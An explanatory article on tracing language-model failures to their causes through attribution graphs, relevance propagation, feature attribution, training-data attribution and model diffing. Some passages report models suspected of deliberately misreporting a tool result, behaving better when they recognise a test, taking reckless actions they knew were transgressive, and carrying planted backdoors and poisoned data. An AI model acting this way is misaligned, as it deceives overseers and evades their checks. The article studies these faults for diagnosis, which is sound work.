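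Testing features one at a time can also mislead when several are involved. If either of two features is enough to cause the mistake, like the two routes to "Austin", suppressing only one doesn't prevent it, so neither looks like a cause. If the mistake requires both features, suppressing either one prevents it, so each looks like the sole cause. Testing pairs would distinguish these cases, but a layer with 128 active features has 8,128 pairs for a single token.

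Later parts of the model can also compensate for a change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure the effect of a component as

effect = L(run with the component's value changed) − L(normal run)

where L is some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Multiply" minus the logit of "Add". The new value comes from a run on a comparison prompt, so it is one that the component really takes. The total effect is the sum of a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through later components, and these can cancel. If a feature directly raises the measure by 3 but also activates later features that lower it by 2.5, suppressing the feature changes the measure by only 0.5.

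Kramár and colleagues found two components whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects, both among those that their fast estimate had wrongly ranked as unimportant. These cases were extreme, since the ratio was 0.77 for the typical component with any direct effect. Still, the possibility of compensation tends to make causes harder to test than symptoms. Late features are easy to test because little can compensate for a change to them, but they are often only symptoms. The causes are more likely to be early features, whose effects compensation can mask more easily because more of the model comes after them.

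### A protocol for testing a suspected cause

A developer who suspects a feature can test it in five stages, which the multiplication mistake illustrates.

Testing a suspected root cause starts with reproducing the failure many times. If the model samples tokens randomly, the failure may appear in only some runs, so one correct run after an intervention may be very weak evidence that the intervention worked. For example, a model that multiplies too early in 60 of 100 runs on the same prompt avoids the mistake 40 per cent of the time without any intervention. *CARE* also replays the model at the mistaken decision to see whether the mistake recurs before using the failure for training.

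Next she changes the feature and measures the new failure rate. Setting a transcoder feature to zero is fairly natural, because most features are inactive on most tokens. If she amplifies the feature, she should keep it within the range it reaches on ordinary text, or the model may respond more to the size of the change than to the feature's meaning. She should also try changing the features that feed into it. To check for causes she has missed, she can use a method from Kramár and colleagues, who test the most likely components individually and then change random subsets of the rest. If each subset contains half of the remaining features, any given pair will appear together in about a quarter of the subsets. After 20 subsets, the chance that she has never tested that pair together is about 0.3 per cent.

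The third stage is to repeat the intervention on random features in the same layer that are about as active. For a last-layer feature, another control is to lower the logit of "Multiply" by the same amount. If that works equally well, she has learned little from the feature about why the model favored multiplying.

She then needs new failures of the same kind that she did not use to choose the feature. Arithmetic failures are easy to collect, because a program can generate expressions and check the answers. They should all involve multiplying too early, since a miscalculation such as "12 × 7 = 82" may have a different cause. She should also suppress the same feature every time. If she succeeds by searching for a new feature in each graph, she has shown that the graphs help her find something to change, but not that the failures share a cause. Because transcoders split concepts into narrow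 features, a group of multiplication features may be a better candidate than feature 91,814 alone.

The last stage is to check behaviour that already worked. The most informative cases are close to the fault, such as 7 × 14 + 7, where the model should multiply first. Questions about subtraction and some ordinary text would reveal broader damage. She should count new failures separately from new successes, because overall accuracy can hide the failures. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to point out the faulty step in a solution so that the first model could try again. On 500 mathematics problems, this corrected 69 wrong answers and spoiled 42 right ones, but overall accuracy shows only the net gain of 5.4 points.

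The combination of results matters more than any one of them.

| New failures of the same kind | Random features | Other behaviour | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly corrected | Little effect | Intact | The feature is a good candidate for the root cause, or close to it |
| Mostly corrected | Also correct them | Intact | Almost any disturbance dislodges the mistake |
| Mostly corrected | Little effect | Damaged | The feature also does necessary work, and the fault is in what activates it |
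| Mostly uncorrected | Little effect | Intact | The feature mattered in the original case, but the failures have different causes |

The third row quite likely applies to the multiplication mistake, since a model that does arithmetic needs its multiplication features. The repair would then need to correct when those features activate. Attention may partly determine this, because the model has to track which brackets are still open, and an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns would not show how it does so.

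## Diagnosing failures on realistic tasks

The multiplication mistake is easy to investigate because the expression is short and the right next step is clear. In ordinary use, a failure may follow thousands of tokens of instructions and documents, and several continuations might have been acceptable. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures on four public benchmarks and tested how many they could explain from the model's internals.

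### Comparing a wrong token with a right one

The researchers ask why a model wrote one particular wrong token instead of one particular right one, an approach called contrastive attribution. In one case, the small model Qwen3-0.6B had to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan without using any commas. It began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. A suitable alternative was "and". The quantity to explain is the difference between the two logits:

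Δℓ = ℓ(comma) − ℓ(and) = h · (u_comma − u_and)

Here h is the last layer's vector at the current position, and a token's logit is the dot product of h and that token's own vector u. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally. For example, either token could follow a completed phrase, so the parts of the model that detect the end of a phrase may raise both logits. The remaining difference comes from whatever favoured the comma over "and".

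To trace Δℓ back to the prompt, the researchers use layer-wise relevance propagation. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe methods of this family as redistributing a prediction's logit through the network. The calculation starts at the output and divides Δℓ among the vectors in the last layer. It then divides each vector's share among the vectors in the layer before, and continues down to the input tokens. The relevance of vector i is the total it receives:

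R_i = Σ_j R(i←j)

where R(i←j) is the part of later vector j's share that goes to i. Positive relevance supports the wrong token, and negative relevance supports the right one. In practice, software multiplies each number in a vector by the rate at which Δℓ changes with that number. A value of 3 with a rate of 2 gets a relevance of 6. Special rules adjust the rates at the model's non-linear operations.

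Those rules are a choice, and the relevance scores they produce can depend on the order in which a network does a calculation. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4, and the rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives 12 of the final 24, and the 2 and the 3 receive 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12, so a different input looks most important even though the output is the same. Relevance scores therefore need to be checked by experiment, just as the edges of a transcoder graph do.

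### Graphs for long prompts

The average prompt on one of the four benchmarks had 12,374 tokens. At 88 active features per token, its transcoder graph would have about 1.1 million feature nodes. Tan and colleagues instead use one node per token in each layer. A node's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all the numbers in that token's vector at that layer. Like neuron graphs, these graphs need no transcoders, but their nodes have no meaning beyond their position. Such a graph can show that the word "brackets" influenced the output through layer 16, but not what information it contributed there.

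Finding the edges between two layers would normally take one backward pass for each token in the later layer. To save time, the researchers process several copies of the prompt at once and trace a different token in each. With n tokens and B copies, the number of passes falls from n to n/B, rounded up, so 8 copies would reduce 12,374 passes to 1,547. They also skip vectors with very little relevance and keep only the largest edges, which together carry 85 per cent of the relevance between the two layers.

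With 16 copies, the calculation for a 63-token prompt on Qwen3-0.6B took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.26. For a 1,508-token prompt, 8 copies worked best and cut the time from 6.23 seconds to 2.67. In the documentation for Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the public code for this method, the developers claim that batching makes graphs of more than 10,000 tokens feasible. Their published timings stop at 1,508 tokens, where batching helped much less than it did for the 63-token prompt.

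### Most failures did not qualify

The method needs a pair of tokens, one wrong and one right. Four large language models independently proposed the first wrong token in each failed answer, and people reviewed the cases where at least two agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the right one had to correct the answer. The wrong token's logit also had to be more than 1 higher than the right token's, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

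| Benchmark | Task | Failures | With a usable pair | Approximate number | Traces in the structural analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following written instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 55 | 21 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with software tools | 300 | 17.0% | 51 | 0 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 37 | 17 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 53 | 19 |
| Total | | 926 | 21% | 196 | 57 |

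The most common obstacle was that changing a single token would not have corrected the answer. This excluded about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. On EvalPlus, the researchers could not identify the first wrong token in 43 per cent of cases. The remaining failures each depended on one token choice, which makes them the most suitable for this kind of analysis. The sample leaves out failures that build up gradually or happen because the model can't do the task at all. Even if the method explained every remaining case, it would cover only about a fifth of the failures.

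Locating the wrong token is uncertain. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models chose the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89 per cent. A difference of three places can matter because an attribution graph explains only one token.

An appendix on graph structure covers 57 traces and describes them as all the clean ones, but the rates in the main text imply about 196. The 57 are probably an earlier batch. On EvalPlus, for instance, two people labelled 19 cases before agreeing on common definitions and 34 afterwards, which adds up to the expected 53. The IFEval count may also be low because its 21 cases come only from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, while the main text also lists the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions. The appendix leaves out GAIA2, so its results do not cover the long prompts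 the method was designed for.

### What the heatmaps explained

Before making a graph, Tan and colleagues coloured each token in the prompt by its relevance. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, this heatmap was enough to explain most of the failures. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with a graph.

The graph seems to have explained few failures that the heatmap couldn't. The heatmap was enough for 34 of the 57 traces in the appendix. In nearly the same set of cases, the annotators could explain 35 with at least one of the two methods: 18 of 21 on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH. The two counts come from different stages of the labelling, so they may not match case by case. Still, it makes sense for a developer to start with the heatmap, which takes a single backward pass.

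The most common explanation was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. In the itinerary example, the word "commas" should have counted strongly against the comma, as it did in the 4-billion-parameter version but not in Qwen3-0.6B. In other failures, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. One programming task asked for the even digits between a and b in ascending order, even when a was larger. The model wrote a loop that started at a instead of at the smaller number, and the heatmap showed a strong influence from the "(a" in the function's first line.

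These explanations are less informative than they may appear. If a model uses a comma after being told not to, anyone could guess that the instruction had too little effect. The heatmap supports this guess over the alternative that something else in the prompt encouraged the comma. But the method does not show how much weight a word should have had, so it cannot establish that the weight was too low. Comparing the model with a larger one that succeeds is a reasonable substitute for that missing standard.

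The classification also depended on judgement. The two annotators judged whether and how each case was explained. Before discussing their definitions, they agreed on 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 88 per cent, but they measured this only on EvalPlus.

To check the relevance scores, the researchers took 60 failures from all four benchmarks and masked the most relevant prompt tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output token. This worked every time and took an average of 1.7 tokens, while an ordinary gradient method needed 3.7 and worked in 96.7 per cent of cases. The scores therefore do identify influential tokens. However, the model did not have to choose the right token afterwards, and the researchers did not compare the results with masking random tokens. The 60 cases presumably included some of the unexplained mathematics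 failures. If so, a developer can stop a model from preferring a wrong token without understanding why it did.

In one of those failures, Qwen3-0.6B had written "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. The expression contained all the necessary information, so knowing which tokens mattered is little help. The model miscalculated the power, and that calculation takes place inside vectors that the graph treats as single nodes. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons in such cases. Transcoder features would be another option for short expressions.

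### An example where the graph helped

One IFEval prompt contains a request for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, followed by the instruction "First repeat the request above word for word without change, then give your answer." Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly. According to the researchers, it should then have written the opening brackets of the first name, but it wrote "First". The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for the brackets, so the model assigned "First" about 190 times the probability.

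The heatmap was inconclusive because the bracket instruction had considerable influence in the right direction. The graph shows how the influence of the two parts of the prompt changed across the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

| Layer | Development |
|---|---|
| Before 16 | The influence of "First" and that of the brackets grow at similar rates |
| 16 | The brackets' influence jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtakes that of "First", with help from words such as "brackets such as" |
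| 18 and 20 | "First" makes large contributions at the position where the model is choosing the next token |
| 22 | The brackets make a large contribution |
| 23 | "First" makes another |
| 24 | The brackets make another |
| Output | "First" is ahead by 5.25 |

The brackets were ahead at layer 16, so the model did not simply overlook them. The word "First" comes directly after the request in the prompt, so it most likely gained in the later layers because the model was copying the prompt and did not stop at the end of the request. The graph can't confirm this, because it has no node for copying. Tan and colleagues also did not report suppressing the contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 to see whether the model would then write the brackets.

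A simpler test would be to change "First repeat" to "Begin by repeating" in the prompt. If the model then writes "Begin" after the request, copying is almost certainly the problem. Someone reading the failed answer could have thought of this test without a graph, but the graph shows where in the model to look, which matters if the developer plans to change the weights.

### Graph structure did not reveal types of failure

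If failures with the same cause produced similar graphs, a developer could sort thousands of failures automatically and investigate one from each group. The researchers tried this on the 23 traces that the heatmap had not explained. A clustering algorithm divided them into groups of 13, 3 and 7 according to how relevance built up through the layers. The researchers then grouped the same traces by whether the relevance came from the current position, the first token in the text, or the other tokens. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of −0.004, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the average for random ones. The test could have missed a real pattern with so few traces, but its result does not support automatic sorting.

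Across the traces as a whole, other tokens contributed most in the middle layers, and the largest changes usually occurred between layers 20 and 26. Tan and colleagues recommend concentrating interventions on the last six to eight layers. The evidence for this is weak because they did not graph correct answers for comparison. The average size of the relevance scores grows from 0.66 at the input to 18.85 in the last layer, so large changes near the end may be normal. A late intervention is also more likely to treat a symptom rather than its cause, as with the last-layer multiplication feature.

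### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues also tested larger versions of Qwen3 on the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B had failed. Most of the wrong preferences weakened or reversed. The instructions clearly favoured the right tokens in the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they had not done in the smallest model.

They then followed one open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through training. Its developers have released many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researchers collected failures from the checkpoint at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They examined the same failures at eight checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, one after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and three from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

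The preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily. The largest change in relevance came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and another came between steps 8,000 and 10,000. In both periods, the task text and the answer so far came to favour the wrong token less, while the influence of the instructions changed more gradually. Preference training moved all three further towards the right token. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because the earlier stages had already corrected most of the failures.

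The researchers take these shifts as evidence that the models improved in the intended way rather than by superficial means. But relevance divides Δℓ among the parts of the prompt, so when Δℓ falls, the relevance of some parts has to fall too. Only the way the fall is distributed among the parts is additional evidence. The researchers also chose cases that the step-1,000 checkpoint got wrong, and some of these would probably have improved at the next checkpoint by chance. Following a sample of cases that it got right as well would show how many got worse. This analysis can help a developer narrow down when a fault appeared or disappeared, but not which training examples were responsible.

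### OpenAI's search for features behind bad answers

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) studied two faulty models at OpenAI. OpenAI had fine-tuned the first to give inaccurate health information, and it had begun to behave badly on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

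They looked for the responsible features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activations of one middle layer into features. They typically use one with 2 million features, too many to suppress one at a time, so they estimate the effect of each:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average of a over many prompts. The loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the activations. Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.1. Then δ is 0.2, and returning the feature to its average would make the answer about 18 per cent less probable.

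Because the baseline is the average rather than zero, a feature that is unusually inactive can also get a high score, whereas a transcoder graph would leave it out. Such features can matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice weakened features related to a helpful assistant, and that these features help cause good behaviour.

For each prompt, Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected a bad answer and an acceptable one from the same model, and subtracted the scores. They had 35 pairs for the health model and 148 for the other. The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, so the scores identify features that made bad answers more likely in general. They do not explain why one attempt turned out badly and another did not, because that difference came from random sampling.

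The researchers tested the 100 highest-scoring features by suppressing each one in the faulty model and amplifying it in a better-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of these features had larger effects than random features. The same feature, which the researchers named "provocative", ranked first for both models. It was most active on emotionally charged political writing. Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsements by 40 per cent, more than any other feature they tested.

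This is stronger evidence than Tan and colleagues have for their explanations, because it comes from interventions on many new answers with random controls. The diagnosis is still incomplete. The method ranks features without connecting them, so it doesn't show what activates the provocative feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also don't report what else changed when they suppressed that feature, which a model may need to write a persuasive speech.

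The researchers compared their method with an earlier one, which selects the features whose activations differ most between a faulty model and a good one. The earlier method found fewer features that changed the behaviour. They did not test whether a developer could have diagnosed the faults without looking inside the model. OpenAI already knew the cause of the health model's fault, having created it deliberately. In its earlier work on emergent misalignment, OpenAI found that reading a reasoning model's chain of thought was also useful, though not every model writes one.

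### Anthropic's investigations of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several investigations of this large commercial model before its release. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the weights are not public. Anthropic also does not say how many other failures it tried to explain without success.

During automated tests of Claude's behaviour, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem. The correct answer was 491, and Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether Claude had misreported the result on purpose.

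Anthropic made an attribution graph using a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder. The graph showed two competing influences on the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Another feature, for numbers ending in 91, was active on the original question, because the model had already worked out the answer before it used the tool. The second influence was stronger. Anthropic concluded that the model had repeated its own earlier answer, not that it had set out to deceive.

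The deception features became active only after the model had written "491". To check what these features meant, the researchers used an activation oracle, a language model they had trained to describe activations in words. It described the answer as deceptive. They also had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote questions such as "are you sure?" Both results suggest that the model represented its report of 491 as false after writing it. Neither result tests the graph's explanation of why the model wrote 491, and Anthropic reports no experiment in which it suppressed the earlier answer.

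Simpler experiments could have tested much of this account. If the model gives 491 without the tool, and still reports 491 when the tool returns 350 or 600, it is probably relying on its own calculation. These experiments would not settle whether it also intended to deceive, and the graph is more useful for that question. Intent affects the repair, because a model that substitutes its own answer without intending to deceive may mainly need practice in reporting surprising results accurately.

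In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in a different language. One message began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia was already active at the word "next", before the more obvious clue "vodka", and the activation oracle also described the text as Russian at that point. The researchers found similarly early signs of the user's supposed language in four other conversations, involving Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

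In this case, examining the model's internals corrected a guess that most readers of the conversation would have made. Cutting the message off before "vodka" and asking the model to guess the writer's native language might also have corrected it. Anthropic did not report whether suppressing the Russia feature made the model answer in English, so the evidence shows when the model made the inference but not whether the inference caused the language switch.

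Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic did intervene, because its researchers worried that the model might behave better in tests when it recognised them as tests. They subtracted activations on paired prompts to find directions that represented being tested, then suppressed these directions while the model ran. Suppressing one direction moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing random directions had much smaller effects. Anthropic acknowledges two possible explanations: the model may behave worse when it believes a situation is real, or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. This method needs only pairs of prompts, so it takes far less work than building a graph.

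Later investigations at Anthropic seem to rely heavily on individual features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes using gradients to select causally important features, much as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions and that its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. Like the deception features, this finding does not explain why the model took the actions.

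During training, Claude Opus 4.6 also repeatedly calculated the correct area in a geometry problem, 24, and then wrote 48. An attribution graph traced the "48" to a feature that promotes writing that number and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model had therefore probably memorised the wrong answer rather than miscalculated. Anthropic had to look at the model's training on that problem to learn how it came to memorise 48.

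## Tracing a fault back to training

An attribution graph depends only on the prompt, the model's weights and the transcoders. If two training runs on different data produced the same weights, their graphs would be identical.

This limit applies to both causes VentureBeat suggests. Llama may multiply before it has finished the brackets because its training included too few solutions with nested brackets. Or its training may have included plenty of these, but far more problems in which multiplying straight away was correct, and learning from those problems interfered with learning from the nested-bracket solutions. Either cause could produce a multiplication feature that activates too early, and the graph might look much the same in both cases.

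### Estimating the effect of one training example

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would differ if a particular example had been missing from the training data. The exact method is to remove the example, train the model again and compare the outputs. Testing 5,000 examples individually this way would take 5,000 more training runs. Influence functions, a statistical method that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining.

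Let t be a prompt together with the model's bad answer, and let z be one of N training examples. The gradient g(z) is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the loss on z changes as that weight changes. Removing z changes the loss on t by about

ΔL(t) ≈ (1/N) · g(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. At the end of training, the gradients from all the examples roughly cancel out. Without z, they no longer cancel, so the weights shift. H⁻¹ converts the missing gradient into that shift, and g(t) converts the shift into a change in the loss on the bad answer.

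Suppose a model has one weight and 100 training examples, and that g(z) is 3, H is 4 and g(t) is 2. Removing z would shift the weight by 3 / (4 × 100) = 0.0075 and raise the loss on the bad answer by 2 × 0.0075 = 0.015. The bad answer would become about 1.5 per cent less probable, so z contributed slightly to the fault.

For a model with 7 billion weights, each gradient contains 7 billion numbers and H contains about 5 × 10¹⁹. Practical methods approximate H or leave it out, but the gradients still take a lot of space. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares methods and reports that one needed 25.1 gigabytes of memory for Llama 2 7B, about the size of one complete gradient. Storing gradients for 5,000 examples would take about 125 terabytes.

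Gradients are also noisy, because the effect of one example is spread over billions of weights. Short responses tend to have larger gradients than long ones, so a method that multiplies gradients together may rank an example highly just because its response is short.

### Comparing representations instead of weights

Li and colleagues' method, Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), replaces the gradient over all the weights with two vectors from one layer. The first is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which describes how those activations would have to change to make the response more likely.

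RepT joins the two vectors into a signature, which for Llama 2 7B has 8,192 numbers. It scores each training example by the cosine similarity between the example's signature and that of the bad answer. To choose the layer, the researchers run a small set of examples and look for the layer whose activations differ most from the previous layer's. If no layer stands out, they use the last one.

RepT was tested on deliberately planted faults, since nobody knows the true source of most real faults. Three models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions mixed with a small number of bad examples. Some examples complied with harmful requests. Others created a backdoor, in which the token "TY" at the start of a prompt changed the sentiment of the reply. The rest contained factual errors, replacing silver's symbol Ag with Na (sodium) or Canada with Korea.

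The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns give the percentage of planted examples among the 100 that each method ranked highest.

| Planted fault | Bad examples | Fault rate after clean training | Fault rate after mixed training | RepT | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 250 of 5,000 | 11.4% | 100% | 100% | 45.3% |
| Backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 5.1% |
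| Silver as Na | 100 of 1,000 | 0% | 87.3% | 98.0% | 44.6% |
| Canada as Korea | 100 of 1,000 | 0% | 79.5% | 88.2% | 37.9% |

The other methods all use gradients over weights. On the backdoor they did no better than picking examples at random, which would give 5 per cent. RepT was also much faster when the researchers had fine-tuned all of Llama 2 7B's weights, finding the harmful examples in 0.43 hours. LESS, the most accurate of the other methods that could run, took 140 hours.

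RepT can also score the individual tokens of a training example. When a model answered that the element with atomic number 47 was Na, the method highlighted "Na" in a training example about the silver in Roman coins. A developer could then correct that word instead of deleting the whole example.

The scores are impressive, but the test suits a method that looks for similarity. Every poisoned prompt in the backdoor data began with "TY", so a simple text search would have found them all. None of the six other methods was a text search. This omission is important because *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

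A RepT score also does not estimate the effect of removing an example from the training data. The method would give the same score to a text with the same signature that the model had never trained on. The clean training runs show that the planted examples caused the faults as a group, but not which of the 250 mattered or whether deleting the 100 highest-ranked ones would have been enough.

### From a high score to a cause

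Influence functions estimate the effect of removing training examples, but their results also need checking. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example may score highly because it and the query share a property that merely tends to occur alongside the one of interest. For the bracket mistake, the highest-scoring examples could be problems that happen to contain 7 and 14. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view, so it would be sensible to compare at least two families.

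Retraining the model without the suspected examples directly tests whether they caused the fault. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, and validating its results this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

Data attribution could in principle start from a feature in an attribution graph. The influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer could replace the loss on the bad answer with the activation of a suspicious feature to look for the training examples that taught the model to activate it on this prompt. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of attribution, and cites a 2026 paper on tracing interpretable units of language models to their origins in training.

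Even a perfect ranking of training examples would be better evidence of interference than of scarce data, because it would include the examples that pushed the model towards the wrong answer but not those missing from the training set. For scarcity, it could at most show that few examples supported the right answer.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who has copies of a model from before and after a stage of training can compare them to investigate what that stage changed. The comparison of Olmo checkpoints showed when the preference for wrong tokens faded. Developers can use model diffing to look for changes in the model's internal computation.

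Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had made the second model from the first by training it on 800,000 samples from its larger reasoning model, R1. In each layer, Hu and colleagues trained a small transcoder T, called an adapter, to satisfy

MLP_before(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_after(x)

An adapter needs far fewer features than an ordinary transcoder because it has to reproduce only what changed in the MLP's behavior, rather than everything the MLP does. The adapter the researchers studied most closely averaged 1.4 active features per layer for each token, compared with 20 to 200 in typical methods that reconstruct everything.

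The adapters model only the MLPs, so the researchers took all other weights, including attention, from the later model. To check that the MLPs mattered, they also combined those weights with the old MLPs and no adapter. This hybrid's most likely next token differed from the later model's 28.5 per cent of the time, and the hybrid showed little sign of the long reasoning. With adapters, the rate fell to between 9.2 and 13.6 per cent, and the model typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy gained from the training.

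Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider their work. In one problem, the model with adapters had to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens, it correctly concluded that the sum was 70. Its most likely next token was "Wait", and Hu and colleagues made an attribution graph to find out why.

The strongest influences came from features that promote words such as "Wait". These features got some of their input from other features that are active only on the prompt's formatting tokens, which are the same in every conversation. Most of the remaining influence came directly from the text through the older model's computation, and earlier uses of words like "Wait" also contributed.

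The graph showed no meaningful influence from the answer "70" and no adapter features for checking work or expressing uncertainty. The researchers found similar graphs for other uses of "Wait". The graph therefore gives no evidence that the model wrote "Wait" because it had noticed a possible mistake. It doesn't rule this out either, because this kind of graph has no separate nodes for the older model's computation. If that computation already represented doubt, the new features could be responding to it.

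Hu and colleagues then tested the explanation on whole solutions. They selected 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to the formatting, together 2.4 per cent of the adapter's features. Removing both groups cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of the responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth, a set of competition problems. Modifying as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

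Suppressing the same features in the real later model also shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy. This result is much stronger evidence than the two corrected arithmetic mistakes, because it covers many problems and includes random controls.

An adapter narrows the search to one stage of training and shows what that stage added, but it does not identify which training examples caused the fault. The R1 transcripts that contain "Wait" are the obvious candidates here, but confirming this would require retraining without those passages. The method also requires both versions of the model, and it would miss a fault that training introduced through attention.

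### From Russian replies to faulty data

Anthropic has published a case in which researchers traced a symptom to faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian or another language. Anthropic's system card did not name a cause in the data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) named one three months later in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

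A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The system card's "activation oracle" was probably an early version of this tool, since both accounts describe the same investigation.

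For the message about drinking vodka, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the writer's first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some foreign-language training examples had prompts translated into English but responses still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the original language from traces of translation and answer in it. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

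The hypothesis came from the autoencoder, and people then connected it to the data. Anthropic used an attribution graph in a different investigation, of the tool that returned 492, but not to find the faulty examples.

The evidence that these examples caused the fault is good but incomplete. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter summary of the research, refers to "training data that caused this". The paper more cautiously treats the data as corroborating the hypothesis. Its account of the case does not give the number of faulty examples or describe retraining the model without them.

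A developer might also have found the data without looking inside the model. When a model answers English prompts in Russian, an obvious step is to search the training set for English prompts with Russian responses, which language-identification software could do automatically. The descriptions were more useful for explaining why the fault appeared on some English messages and not others. They need checking, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false details about the text. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, especially when the themes recurred over several tokens.

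The model failed in this case because some of its training examples were wrong. VentureBeat suggested two other causes, too few examples and competition between useful tasks, but neither applied here. A developer should probably look for such errors first because they are the easiest to correct.

### Separating scarce data from interference

If the data contain no obvious errors, the developer can test the other two causes by changing the training mixture. For the bracket mistake, she could add solutions with nested brackets or remove some of the problems in which multiplying immediately is right. She should keep the total amount of training the same by adjusting the amount of unrelated text. The benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* likewise fixes the training procedure and changes one property of the data at a time.

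| Adding nested-bracket solutions | Removing competing problems | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | Has no effect | Scarce data |
| Corrects the mistake | Corrects the mistake | Interference that more data can outweigh |
| Has no effect | Corrects the mistake | Interference |
| Has no effect | Has no effect | Another cause, such as a model too small for the task |

Adding nested-bracket solutions to the training data is the more natural test, but it can't separate the causes by itself. It would help whether those solutions were too scarce or other problems were competing with them. Removing the competing problems is more informative, because it should make little difference if nothing was interfering.

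A cheaper test measures whether the two kinds of problem pull the weights in opposite directions. Let g_A be the average gradient on nested-bracket problems and g_B the average gradient on the competing ones. A small training step on the competing problems, with step size η, changes the loss on nested brackets by about

ΔL_A ≈ −η · (g_A · g_B)

Suppose the model has only two weights, with g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −5, so a step of size 0.01 on the competing problems raises the loss on nested brackets by about 0.05. Researchers call this gradient conflict. If the dot product were zero or positive, the competing problems would do no immediate harm, and scarcity would be the better explanation.

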